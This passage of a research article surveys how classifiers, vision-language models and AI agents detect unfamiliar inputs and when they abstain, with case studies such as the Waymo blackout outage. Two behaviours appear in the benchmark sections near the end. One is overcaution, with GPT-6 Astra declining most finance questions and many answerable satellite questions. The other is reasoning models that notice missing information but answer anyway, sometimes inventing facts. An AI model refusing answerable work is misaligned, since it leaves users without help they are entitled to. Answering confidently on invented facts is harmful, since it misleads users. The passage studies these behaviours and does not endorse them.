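The paper also compares TARDIS with other methods and reports that its average AUROC for new classes is 0.95. But the average of the ten results above is only about 0.88, so the comparison isn't good evidence that TARDIS is better.

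New places were mostly easier to detect. The AUROC was 0.89 for eastern Europe after training on western Europe, and it ranged from 0.93 to 1.00 in six comparisons using disaster images. For instance, the features of a network trained on a flood in Nepal almost perfectly distinguished that flood from one in the American Midwest. But the network may still label buildings in the Midwest correctly.

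### Unfamiliar but correct

Omitting every area flagged as unfamiliar can leave much of a usable map blank, because the classifier may still label those areas correctly. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) checked whether outlier flags matched classification errors on SAMPLE and MSTAR, two research collections of radar images of military vehicles. The detector flagged most of the original SAMPLE images, yet the classifiers still labelled them accurately. It flagged fewer of the MSTAR images taken from similar angles, but the classifiers were less accurate on that set. The paper concludes that its detection method is a poor guide to whether a classifier can still label images accurately.

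Ekim and colleagues found a closer link between the detector's scores and accuracy across countries in a network that outlines farm fields. In Portugal, Cambodia and Vietnam, where the network did poorly, the detector also tended to be less decisive about whether images were familiar. They also ran the detector on 1,200 random places around the world, and it often flagged deserts and polar regions. Those flags may have little practical value, and flags on unfamiliar farmland would be more useful. Few people need a map of fields in the Sahara, and the correct label for most of it is "background", which is already on the network's list.

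The checks are at least cheap. Ekim and colleagues estimate that one graphics processor could screen mainland Africa in under four hours.

Researchers can correct for some unfamiliar conditions instead of having the classifier flag them. Crops look different on the same date in a warm year and a cold one because they are at different stages of growth. In *T3S*, Turkoglu, Ledain and colleagues (2025) replace calendar dates with accumulated warmth, measured in growing degree days. A crop accumulates 500 degree days in 50 days if each day is 10°C above the minimum temperature for growth, or in 40 days if each is 12.5°C above. The classifier then compares images at equal accumulated warmth, when the crops should be at similar stages. This improved accuracy and calibration in new years and regions. It doesn't help the classifier recognise a crop missing from its list, and better calibration on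 known crops could make a wrong label look more trustworthy than it is.

Researchers can also test crop maps across seasons with *SwissCrop25* (2026), a national benchmark covering several years. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) says that unfamiliar inputs have received relatively little attention in satellite-image analysis. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RS-OOD*, argue that methods designed for ordinary photographs suit satellite images poorly, partly because labelled data are scarce and scenes contain structures at many scales. The highway result illustrates the difficulty with scale.

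### What published confidence means

Dynamic World publishes a probability for each of its nine classes alongside the most likely label, so users can ignore uncertain pixels. A high probability doesn't rule out an unseen class, but Dynamic World partly avoids that problem by using broad classes. Nearly all land fits one of the nine, and a sunflower field, for example, is correctly labelled "crops". A map that distinguishes maize from wheat is more useful for forecasting harvests, but many more kinds of land cover can fall outside its classes. Map-makers could combine broad and specific classes by labelling a field "crop, type unknown" when they are sure only that it is farmland, which loses less information than leaving it blank.

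Other maps show how much the models in an ensemble disagree, or a range around each predicted value, as Wadoux's soil maps of France do. In *Bayesian Deep Learning for Spatial Interpolation in the Presence of Auxiliary Information*, Kirkwood, Economou and colleagues (2022) used dropout to make a national map of calcium in stream sediments, and its uncertainty estimates were almost perfectly calibrated. But like Wadoux, they tested only within the area they mapped.

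### When other people use the map

Errors in one map can pass into other maps that use it as input. Meyer and Pebesma note that researchers have used global soil maps to map soil bacteria and nematodes (tiny worms). The nematode map covers central Africa and north-east Asia, although it had no samples from either. Someone who uses it may not know which values are based on local samples and which are based on another model's soil predictions.

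Meyer and Pebesma say that people increasingly question global maps made with machine learning, and cite the critical response to a map of where the world could restore forests. They also warn that errors in such maps could mislead conservation planners.

Gawlikowski and colleagues describe two other hypothetical harms. A model trained to detect buildings in Europe could misjudge building density in Africa or Asia and so distort policy. After an earthquake, unreliable predictions could send a rescue team to the wrong site, and people could die as a result. An actual case of distorted policy would be hard to trace, because a policy usually draws on many sources and its effects may take years to appear.

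In the earthquake example, harm would come almost as fast as on the road, because rescuers have to act within hours and have no time to visit 400 random buildings and correct the totals. Leaving unfamiliar areas blank could also do harm if the rescuers took a blank to mean no damage. Sending those images to an analyst first would be safer, since a person can often recognise a collapsed building even in a city unlike any in the training data.

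## What does abstaining cost, and who takes over?

An analyst can check only a limited number of doubtful images of collapsed buildings in an hour. Abstaining always has some drawback, such as taking up an expert's time, giving a patient an extra appointment or making a car hold up traffic. A system should therefore abstain only when giving a label would probably do more harm than abstaining.

The rule that Kompa and colleagues describe for medical classifiers, known as Chow's rule, makes this comparison exact. If a wrong label costs 1 and abstaining costs d, giving the most probable label, with probability p_max, has an expected cost of 1 − p_max. The system should therefore abstain when

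p_max < 1 − d

If a referral is a twentieth as bad as a wrong diagnosis, d is 0.05 and the system abstains when its largest class probability is below 95%. If abstaining is half as bad as an error, a classifier with two classes never abstains, because its largest probability can't fall below 50%.

The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. Say we assign a loss of 100 to a missed skin cancer, 1 to an unnecessary biopsy and 0.5 to a referral to a dermatologist. For a patient with a 2% chance of cancer, reassurance has an expected loss of 2 and a biopsy has an expected loss of 0.98, so referral is the best choice. With these values, the system should refer every patient whose chance of cancer is between 0.5% and 50%.

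### Adding unseen classes

Chow's rule assumes that the right class is on the list. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the best rule when it may not be. The system should abstain when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p_max) + c_out × r(x) > c_in

Here c_in is the cost of abstaining on an image of a known class, and c_out is the cost of labelling an image of an unseen class. The ratio r(x) is the density of unseen-class images at x divided by that of known-class images. The first term reflects uncertainty about which known class is correct, and the second reflects uncertainty about whether the image belongs to any known class. If c_out is zero, the formula becomes Chow's rule with d = c_in / (1 − c_in).

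A classifier labelled the Merkel cell carcinoma a vascular lesion with 85% probability, so the label's expected cost is 0.15. If c_in is 0.2 and the system ignores unseen classes, c_out is zero and d is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The expected cost is below d, so the system gives the label. If c_out is 0.4 instead, the first term is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. If r(x) is also 0.4, the second term adds 0.16. The total, 0.22, is above 0.2, so the system abstains. It would abstain even at 100% confidence if r(x) were above 0.5. A fixed threshold on the largest probability can't take r(x) into account, and Narasimhan and colleagues show that its decisions can be arbitrarily bad as a result.

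The ratio doesn't reveal how likely it is that a particular image belongs to an unseen class. That also depends on π, the share of all inputs that come from unseen classes:

P(unseen | x) = π × r(x) / (π × r(x) + 1 − π)

Suppose r(x) is 10. At a skin clinic where 20% of patients have an unseen condition, the probability that the input is from an unseen class is 71%. If only one input in 1,000 is from an unseen class, the probability is 1%. The system may therefore need to abstain on an image in one place and label the same image, with the same score, in another. In the rule above, π affects the two costs, which depend on the share of known-class inputs and on how often the system may abstain.

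Developers can't estimate π from images of known classes, however many they collect. Narasimhan and colleagues suggest estimating it from unlabelled images that the system has logged in use. They train an extra output to tell logged images from known-class ones, and use it to estimate how common any image is in the log relative to the known-class data. Images that are certain to be of a known class come only from the known-class share of the log, so if they are 0.9 times as common in the log as in the known-class data, about 90% of the log is from known classes and 10% is from unseen ones.

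This works best if the log contains the same unseen classes that turn up later. In one test, the known classes were those of CIFAR-100 and the unseen images were photographs of house numbers. The researchers measured the average penalty for errors across different rates of abstaining, counting labelling an unseen-class image as three times as bad as mislabelling a known-class one. Abstaining when the largest class probability was low gave an average penalty of 0.307. Their method lowered this to 0.221 when house numbers made up 10% of the log, but gave 0.315 even when other kinds of photograph made up 90% of it.

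### When under 1% of alarms are real

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are from unseen classes. It flags 40% of the unseen-class inputs, close to the rate Belghazi and Lopez-Paz measured with an ordinary network, and 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Unseen classes** | 40 | 60 |
| **Known classes** | 4,995 | 94,905 |

The system misses 60 unseen-class inputs, and only 40 of its 5,035 alarms (0.8%) are real, so someone who checked them all might well stop looking carefully. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common the unseen classes are. If unseen-class inputs made up 20% of the total, as in the skin clinic, the same system would catch 8,000 of them and raise 4,000 false alarms, so two-thirds of its alarms would be real.

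In the first case, abstaining prevents 40 errors on unseen classes. If it prevented no others, it would be worthwhile only if an abstention were less than 0.8% as bad as an error. But the classifier would often mislabel known-class images with high uncertainty scores too. If it would have mislabelled 30% of the flagged known-class images, abstaining prevents about 1,540 errors in total and is worthwhile if an abstention is up to 31% as bad as an error. Where unseen classes are rare, most of the benefit of abstaining may therefore come from hard images of known classes.

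### Combining evidence over time

A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 100,000 frames in less than three hours. At the error rates above, the classifier would raise a false alarm about every two seconds, and a car that braked each time would be undriveable.

The car could instead respond only if the score exceeds the threshold in at least three of the ten frames taken in a second. If errors in different frames were independent, an unseen object that exceeds the threshold in 40% of single frames would trigger this rule in 83% of one-second periods. Ordinary scenes would trigger it in 1.2% of periods, or about once every 87 seconds.

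Real gains are smaller because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. In all ten, a pedestrian in an odd costume looks odd, and an object from an unseen class that resembles a car may look like one. The errors become less alike as the car gets closer and its view of the object changes, but by then it has less room to stop. At 45 mph, a car covers 20 metres while it collects one second of frames, and Uber's one-second braking delay in Tempe showed how dangerous such a wait can be. A car could ease off the accelerator after the first flagged frame and brake harder as the evidence builds up.

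### The San Francisco outage

The calculations so far use the same cost for every abstention. But the cost can rise steeply when many systems abstain at once and rely on the same people for help, as happened to Waymo on 20 December 2025.

A fire at a substation that day cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the affected area. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go and waits for the answer.

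In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says that 829 of its cars spent some time in the area between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number. Answers took longer, and some cars stood still at intersections while they waited. At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo suspended its service about nine minutes later.

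Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests. But the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, over 96% of which ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the 1,593 total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

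Besides causing traffic jams, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. The head of the city's emergency department told a hearing that city staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller had spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

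Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That may be plenty on an ordinary day, when cars need help for unrelated reasons. If each of 800 cars needs help 1% of the time, about eight need it at any moment, and 20 would very rarely need it at once. If an outage raises that 1% to 10%, about 80 cars need help at once.

Delays grow quickly when requests arrive faster than a team can answer them. If a team can answer 20 requests a minute but receives 25, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue could have made Waymo's delays even longer. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so the assistants may have needed to free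 particular cars first.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as it began. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, call for extra permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. Cummings also wants the federal government to require backup remote staff.

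Waymo responded mainly by reducing how often its cars request help. A Waymo director explains in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, that the company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which lets cars there cross dark intersections without contacting an assistant. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also alerts staff so they can act sooner.

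This is a sensible fix for blackouts, since the cars had already crossed thousands of dark signals safely. It removes a human check, though, and the cars that asked for confirmation may have been at the harder intersections. It also works only when Waymo has anticipated what will make many cars uncertain at once. In November 2026 the company paused its San Francisco service again after several robotaxis couldn't get through flooded streets in a storm and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026), *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

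Despite the outage, the state regulator, CPUC, approved Waymo's expansion in August, after asking how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had cited the outage in a protest against Waymo's plans to operate in more of California. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) rejects the protest as outside the scope of the review, partly because another agency oversees whether the cars are safe on the road.

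### Stopping, asking for help and handing over

A car that met an unseen class would depend on the same fallbacks as one that met a dark traffic signal, though the signal isn't itself an unseen class. The simplest fallback is to stop, which is usually safe at the side of a quiet road but much less safe in the middle of an intersection. Smith says a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, in a way a human driver wouldn't, arguably shouldn't count as able to handle its own failures. The standard definitions of automated driving set no minimum for how safe the stopping place must be, and Smith has been pushing for one.

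A remote helper can often get the car moving again, but needs a working connection. The San Francisco power outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Senator Edward J. Markey's office surveyed seven companies for *Remote Back Seat Operators* and found that their cars often pull over if they lose contact. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Such delays could seriously affect someone steering a car remotely, but most helpers only give advice, and in San Francisco the wait for an answer mattered far more. None of the companies would disclose how often their cars request help, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge in requests their staff could handle.

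Even when a car is right to stop and ask for help, the person who answers can be wrong. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to a preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. The car acted on the wrong answer, although all seven companies told Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

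A person in the driving seat can take over without a connection, but needs time to do so. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control at 70 mph. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, in which a car at that speed travels 60 to 800 metres. These were not emergencies. People would probably react faster in one, but they might also steer or brake badly because they hadn't yet understood the situation. A handover is therefore of little use for an unknown object detected 50 metres ahead. The car has to brake by itself first, and even then the driver may be looking at a phone, as Uber's operator was in Tempe.

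Hospitals usually have more time to handle abstentions. If a classifier reads 1,000 scans a day and abstains on 5%, a radiologist spending ten minutes on each of the 50 deferred scans needs just over eight hours. The radiologist can start with the most urgent patients, and a scan that waits until the afternoon doesn't block the others. But if a new scanner makes half the scans look unfamiliar, the hospital would need ten radiologists. A sudden rise in abstentions should prompt someone to check the equipment before working through the queue, much as Waymo's new alert is meant to reveal an outage.

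When a satellite-image classifier leaves an area of a map blank, the area can stay that way for months while the rest of the map remains usable. The map-maker can send inspectors, buy sharper images or leave it blank. The gap is a problem for people who need an answer for that area, such as an insurer with a claim from a farm there.

### How clinicians treat deferred cases

An ideal system would abstain when the person taking over is likely to do better, which depends on the person as well as the image. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes CoDoC, a system from Google researchers that takes this approach. CoDoC learns from past patients' records, which include the classifier's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis. It finds the range of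 scores in which clinicians were more reliable than the classifier, and defers new patients with scores in that range to clinicians.

On UK breast screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual process, in which two readers examine each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. It did so without missing more cancers, and it cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5 to 15% with three of five commercial classifiers. But CoDoC uses the classifier's confidence to decide when to defer to a clinician, so it would be unlikely to defer if the classifier confidently mislabeled a disease it wasn't trained on.

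These results came from past records, so no clinician knew that a system had deferred a case. The calculation assumes that knowing would not have changed their decisions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states.

The clinicians read descriptions of real hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. They decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have any combination of the three. Each clinician handled three cases alone and then six with AI. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the AI's predictions or the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to do harm.

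The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. They hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, with the correct ones making up about 11% of those hidden. No real uncertainty score comes close to this accuracy, so the experiment shows how clinicians respond to nearly perfect abstention.

Clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time on conditions where the AI was wrong or the researchers chose to hide its prediction. This fell to 50% when they saw the AI's predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered part of the loss, but clinicians who knew that the AI had deferred left more conditions untreated than when they worked alone. This increase was largest among those who hadn't used AI in their practice before. Jabbour and colleagues note that failing to treat these patients may do more harm than treating them unnecessarily.

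The clinicians may have taken the AI's deferral as a hint that the condition was absent. They had all ticked a box confirming that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", so a clearer explanation might not be enough to prevent this. The study used written cases, and clinicians might be more cautious with a patient in front of them. All three diseases were also known classes, so it is unclear whether a deferral would lead a clinician to consider a rare disease that the AI was not trained to recognize.

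### Who benefits from abstention

Abstaining can raise a classifier's overall accuracy while lowering it for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied five image and text datasets and found that abstaining on low-confidence inputs tended to widen existing accuracy gaps between groups. For some groups, accuracy on the remaining inputs fell as the classifier abstained more.

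Abstaining can lower a classifier's accuracy on a group when the classifier is confidently wrong about that group. Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand is given 100 photographs of cows on beaches. It labels 40 correctly, 30 of them with low confidence because it associates sand with camels. It labels the other 60 as camels, 20 of them with low confidence. Without abstention, its accuracy is 40%. If it abstains on the 50 low-confidence photographs, it labels 10 of the remaining 50 correctly, and its accuracy falls to 20%.

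The same could happen in medicine if a classifier relies on something that usually accompanies a disease, such as a medical device visible on an X-ray. Patients who have the disease but no device would get confident wrong answers, and the system would seldom refer them to a doctor.

Jones and colleagues also trained classifiers to have similar accuracy in every group before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires developers to know which groups to compare and which images belong to each, and hospitals may not have recorded the detail needed to sort the images.

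## Do models trained on web-scale data remove the problem?

A classifier trained on eight skin conditions has no label for a ninth. Developers can now start from a vision-language model, which learns from hundreds of millions or billions of web images and their accompanying text. That text mentions far more things than any list of classes, so the model may be able to name a horse on the road, a Merkel cell carcinoma or a field of sunflowers.

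Training on web-scale data makes "unseen" harder to define. Lu and colleagues call a class known if it is on the list for the current task, whatever the data used in pretraining (the model's initial training on general data) contained. By this definition, a model sorting cows from camels should reject a screwdriver, even if it was pretrained on thousands of pictures of screwdrivers. The definition makes testing easy, but it doesn't identify what is new to the model. To identify that, researchers would need to know what was in the pretraining data. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) points out that they can often observe only part of this data, or none, especially for proprietary models.

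### How CLIP flags an unseen class

Most work on this problem uses CLIP, a vision-language model from OpenAI. One of its two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for text. Training brings the list for an image close to the list for its caption, so the similarity between the two lists measures how well a text fits an image.

A method from *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses this to detect unseen classes:

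1. Write a short description of each known class, such as "a photo of a cow", and convert it into numbers.
2. Do the same for thousands of dictionary words that are unlike any of the known classes.
3. Measure the similarity s between a new image and every description.
4. Add up exp(s/τ) over the known classes to get K, and over the unrelated words to get U. The temperature τ is usually 0.01, which magnifies small differences.
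5. Calculate K / (K + U), the share that goes to known classes, and abstain if it is below a threshold.

Suppose a picture of a screwdriver has a similarity of 0.20 to "cow" and 0.19 to "camel". Softmax over those two gives 73% cow. If the unrelated words include "hand tool", with a similarity of 0.30, the combined probability of cow and camel falls below 0.01%. The extra words provide the "neither" option that an ordinary classifier lacks, and the method needs no training images of the known classes.

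It can fail if the words are badly chosen. *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) describes a photograph of a daisy, a known class, whose similarity was 0.319 to "daisy" but 0.348 to "blue-eyed african daisy", one of the supposedly unrelated words. If we count only the four descriptions the paper lists, the known share is about 3%, so the system would reject an ordinary daisy. A beach also matched "costa rica" better than "beach". *NegRefine* uses a language model to remove proper nouns and subtypes of known classes from the word list.

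Words also represent images imperfectly, because CLIP's numbers for texts and images tend to occupy separate regions. *Respecting Modality Gap* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) starts with the numbers for the words and keeps adjusting them to fit the images that arrive in use. An image with a known share of at least 95% is used to adjust the numbers for the known classes, and one with a known share of 5% or less is used to adjust the rest.

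The table shows their results for the near (harder) and far unseen classes in the OpenOOD benchmark. The known classes are the 1,000 ImageNet classes. FPR95 is the share of unseen-class images accepted as known when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images.

| Method | Near, AUROC | Near, FPR95 | Far, AUROC | Far, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known class names only | 0.60 | 79% | 0.85 | 69% |
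| With unrelated words | 0.75 | 69% | 0.95 | 24% |
| With adjustment in use | 0.86 | 53% | 0.98 | 13% |

The best conventional method in the benchmark had an AUROC of 0.82 on near classes, so this is real progress. But web-scale training alone didn't produce it. Matching images to known class names did worse on near classes than using the largest softmax probability of an ordinary network (0.76), although that network had trained on images of the known classes. Even the best method in the table accepted more than half of the near images. It could also adjust to the thousands of unseen-class images in the test, and it would have much less to learn from in a car that encounters one unseen object a month.

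### Were the test classes unfamiliar?

In the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that CLIP may have learned about the test classes in pretraining, which would inflate its results. If "hand tool" is on the word list, the system can recognise a screwdriver instead of inferring that it is unfamiliar. That helps a car that needs to identify a horse, but such a test doesn't show how the model handles an object it never learned to recognise. The survey recommends testing on more specialised images, such as tissue slides and satellite images.

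Some test sets of "unseen" images also contain known classes. Ansari and colleagues cite a manual check of Places, a common source of such images, in which 59.5% of the sampled images belonged to a known class. A detector that responded only to class would do no better than chance on those images, so its AUROC would be about 0.70. Hu and colleagues report 0.95, so their method probably also responds to other differences, such as Places showing whole scenes while ImageNet mostly shows single objects.

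The same may be true of their tests under changed conditions. AUROC was slightly higher when the known classes were sketches than when they were photographs, presumably because the unseen classes were still photographs and so looked different from the known ones. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that earlier CLIP-based methods did significantly worse under changed conditions.

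*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines unfamiliarity separately for each model instead of using a shared list. A model counts as recognising a concept in an image if their similarity exceeds a threshold. Each model's threshold is set so that about 5% of ordinary background images would exceed it for at least one concept. The researchers tested 37 CLIP-type models on 560 concepts, some fictional or specific to one culture. On the harder images, the best model recognised 59.6%. The average was 48.4% for models released in 2022 and 52.4% for those released in 2025.

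These figures may understate how well models recognize these concepts and how much they have improved. Luo and colleagues chose the harder images because an early CLIP model matched those images poorly to their concepts, and some images from web searches may not show the concept at all. CLIP-type models are also far less capable than the multimodal models behind current chatbots.

Larger models can still be less accurate on unusual images of familiar things. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was 93% accurate on ordinary images but only 58% and 42% accurate on two sets of unusual ones.

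### Declining to answer

A multimodal model such as GPT-5 answers in sentences, so it can abstain by writing "I don't know" or pointing out what is missing. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three kinds of multiple-choice question about images. In the first, the correct answer was removed from the options, so the model had no right answer to choose, like a classifier facing an unseen class. In the second, the options didn't fit the question, and in the third, the question didn't fit the image. Most models of the time struggled with these questions.

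A model that declined every question would score perfectly on the unsolvable ones, so *Dr. No* (2026) reports dual accuracy, which credits a model only if it answers the solvable version of a question and declines the unsolvable version. Many tests also list "unanswerable" as an option. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) argues that such tests measure whether a model can judge answerability when prompted, not whether it abstains unprompted.

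Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) show in *Knowing When Not to Answer* how much the instructions matter. They took questions from ten technical fields, including clinical medicine, and made some unanswerable, for example by masking part of the image or rewriting the question. The table shows results with ordinary instructions, with a strong warning about wrong answers, and with a second agent that checked each answer.

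| Model and set-up | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary | 1% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warning | 42% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, checking agent | 83% | 38% |
| GPT-5, ordinary | 5% | 68% |
| GPT-5, warning | 37% | 62% |
| GPT-5, checking agent | 62% | 54% |

The warning made the models abstain much more often, with little downside, so they could detect many of the missing facts but rarely mentioned them unprompted. The checking agent caught more unanswerable questions but also rejected many answerable ones.

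### Did reasoning training help?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as one about a dog's medicine dose that omitted the dog's weight. Making a model larger had almost no effect on abstention. Two models trained to reason, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without that training and sometimes invented the missing facts. Letting them reason for longer generally made abstention worse.

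The models often detected the problem and answered anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models detected internally that a problem was unsolvable but failed to abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found that models identified missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning, then continued.

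A likely cause is that reasoning training mostly uses problems with a correct answer, so it rarely rewards stopping. Tsvilodub and colleagues changed the reward to penalise any reasoning after the point at which the model had determined whether something was missing. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, and the models remained good at answering questions. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones, but it suggests the harm comes from what the training rewards rather than from reasoning itself.

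Some newer models abstain often. *FinCutBench* (2026) tested five models on 1,800 multiple-choice finance questions from January to September 2026. When "I don't know" was an option, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra declined 96.4% of the questions and got 98.4% of the rest right. GPT-5.6 Terra declined 63.7% and got only 52.2% of the rest right. Without the option, GPT-6 Astra got 53.8% right, about twice the rate expected from guessing, so it had also declined many questions it would otherwise have got right.

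### Rare events on the road

Some developers now build driving systems on vision-language models, hoping that general knowledge will help with events that are rare in driving data. A model that has learned about horses from the web might predict that one could bolt, even if its driving data included no horses. Obstacle avoidance alone can't make that prediction before the horse moves, although it can detect the horse.

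Pretraining may also help a car detect objects outside its known classes. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) fine-tunes large image models such as DINOv2, which were trained on internet-scale data, to label street scenes. It argues that the models' features are enough to separate unfamiliar regions from known classes, without the sample outliers that most of the best road-obstacle methods need.

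There is less reason to expect these models to decline when they should. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading vision-language models on 6,069 pairs of images and robot instructions. The models declined 41.3% of the time when an instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but only 2.6% of the time when it could refer to more than one object. More reasoning effort made OpenAI's GPT-5.4 decline less often.

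The same ambiguity would arise if a passenger asked a robotaxi to stop behind the white van and there were two white vans. But the robot test concerned instructions, so it doesn't show whether a driving model would slow down for an object it couldn't identify. Better recognition alone might not have helped in Waymo's floodwater recall either, because the cars had detected the water and driven on.

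### Diagnosis without a list

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports on the company's study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that asks questions and orders tests instead of picking from a fixed list of diseases. The study compared MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Microsoft AI reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it reports 80% for the system and 47% for the physicians.

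This is strong evidence that systems no longer need to be limited to a fixed list of classes. Such a system can suggest Merkel cell carcinoma without having a class for it or needing hundreds of labelled photographs of it. Ordering a test can also be better than abstaining, because the system gets the information it lacks before answering. If the system ordered a biopsy, the result could identify the cancer however confident the system had been beforehand.

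However, the accuracy figures measure recognition and don't show whether the system was less confident when it was wrong, which a doctor would need to know to decide when to seek a second opinion. A system without a fixed list of diseases can still settle on the wrong one and stop ordering tests too early.

In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, general-purpose models almost never abstained when they should have on MediQ, a set of medical questions with incomplete patient details. The tested models included GPT-4o and o1, which are now old, and a system designed to ask questions should do much better. But many patients would send a single photograph and a short message to a model that isn't designed to ask questions before answering.

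### Reading the satellite record

Foundation models for Earth observation learn general features from large archives of satellite images, and developers then adapt them to tasks such as mapping crops. This should reduce the number of labelled fields they need, so a map could include more crops. However, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe robustness benchmarks for these models in *EarthRecord*, and those benchmarks mainly test degraded images and changed sensors, not crops missing from the map's list.

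*EarthRecord* tests general-purpose AI agents, which write their own code to analyse raw satellite data. Twelve agents each made three attempts at each of 238 questions about land change at 56 sites, such as whether a forest had shrunk. Twelve of the questions could not be answered because there were too few clear images.

| Agent | Declined answerable questions about what was on the ground | Declined unanswerable questions |
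|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4% of attempts | 35 of 36 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39% of attempts | 36 of 36 attempts |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% of attempts | 5 of 36 attempts |

Claude Opus 5.5 came close to ideal abstention on these questions. It also had the highest accuracy on the answerable ones, getting 85% of them right in all three attempts. GPT-6 Astra declined too often. Opus was right in all three attempts on nearly half of the questions that GPT-6 Astra declined every time. Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever declined, so a user would get little warning of its errors.

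Missing images are relatively easy to notice, because an agent can count them. Zhang and colleagues also altered the data from one satellite, usually by scaling its values by up to 20% from 2018 onwards, and left the other satellites' data unchanged. This turned 53.5% of previously correct answers into wrong ones. In one case, an agent reported that a stable forest in Argentina had become less green, even though it had noticed no significant decline in a second satellite's data. Agents blamed the instrument in only 3.5% of the failed attempts.

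The altered data represent changed conditions rather than an unseen class, and real sensor drift is usually subtler. But the test shows that an agent can be good at declining when data are missing and still rely on data that are wrong.

### Fewer failures or rarer ones?

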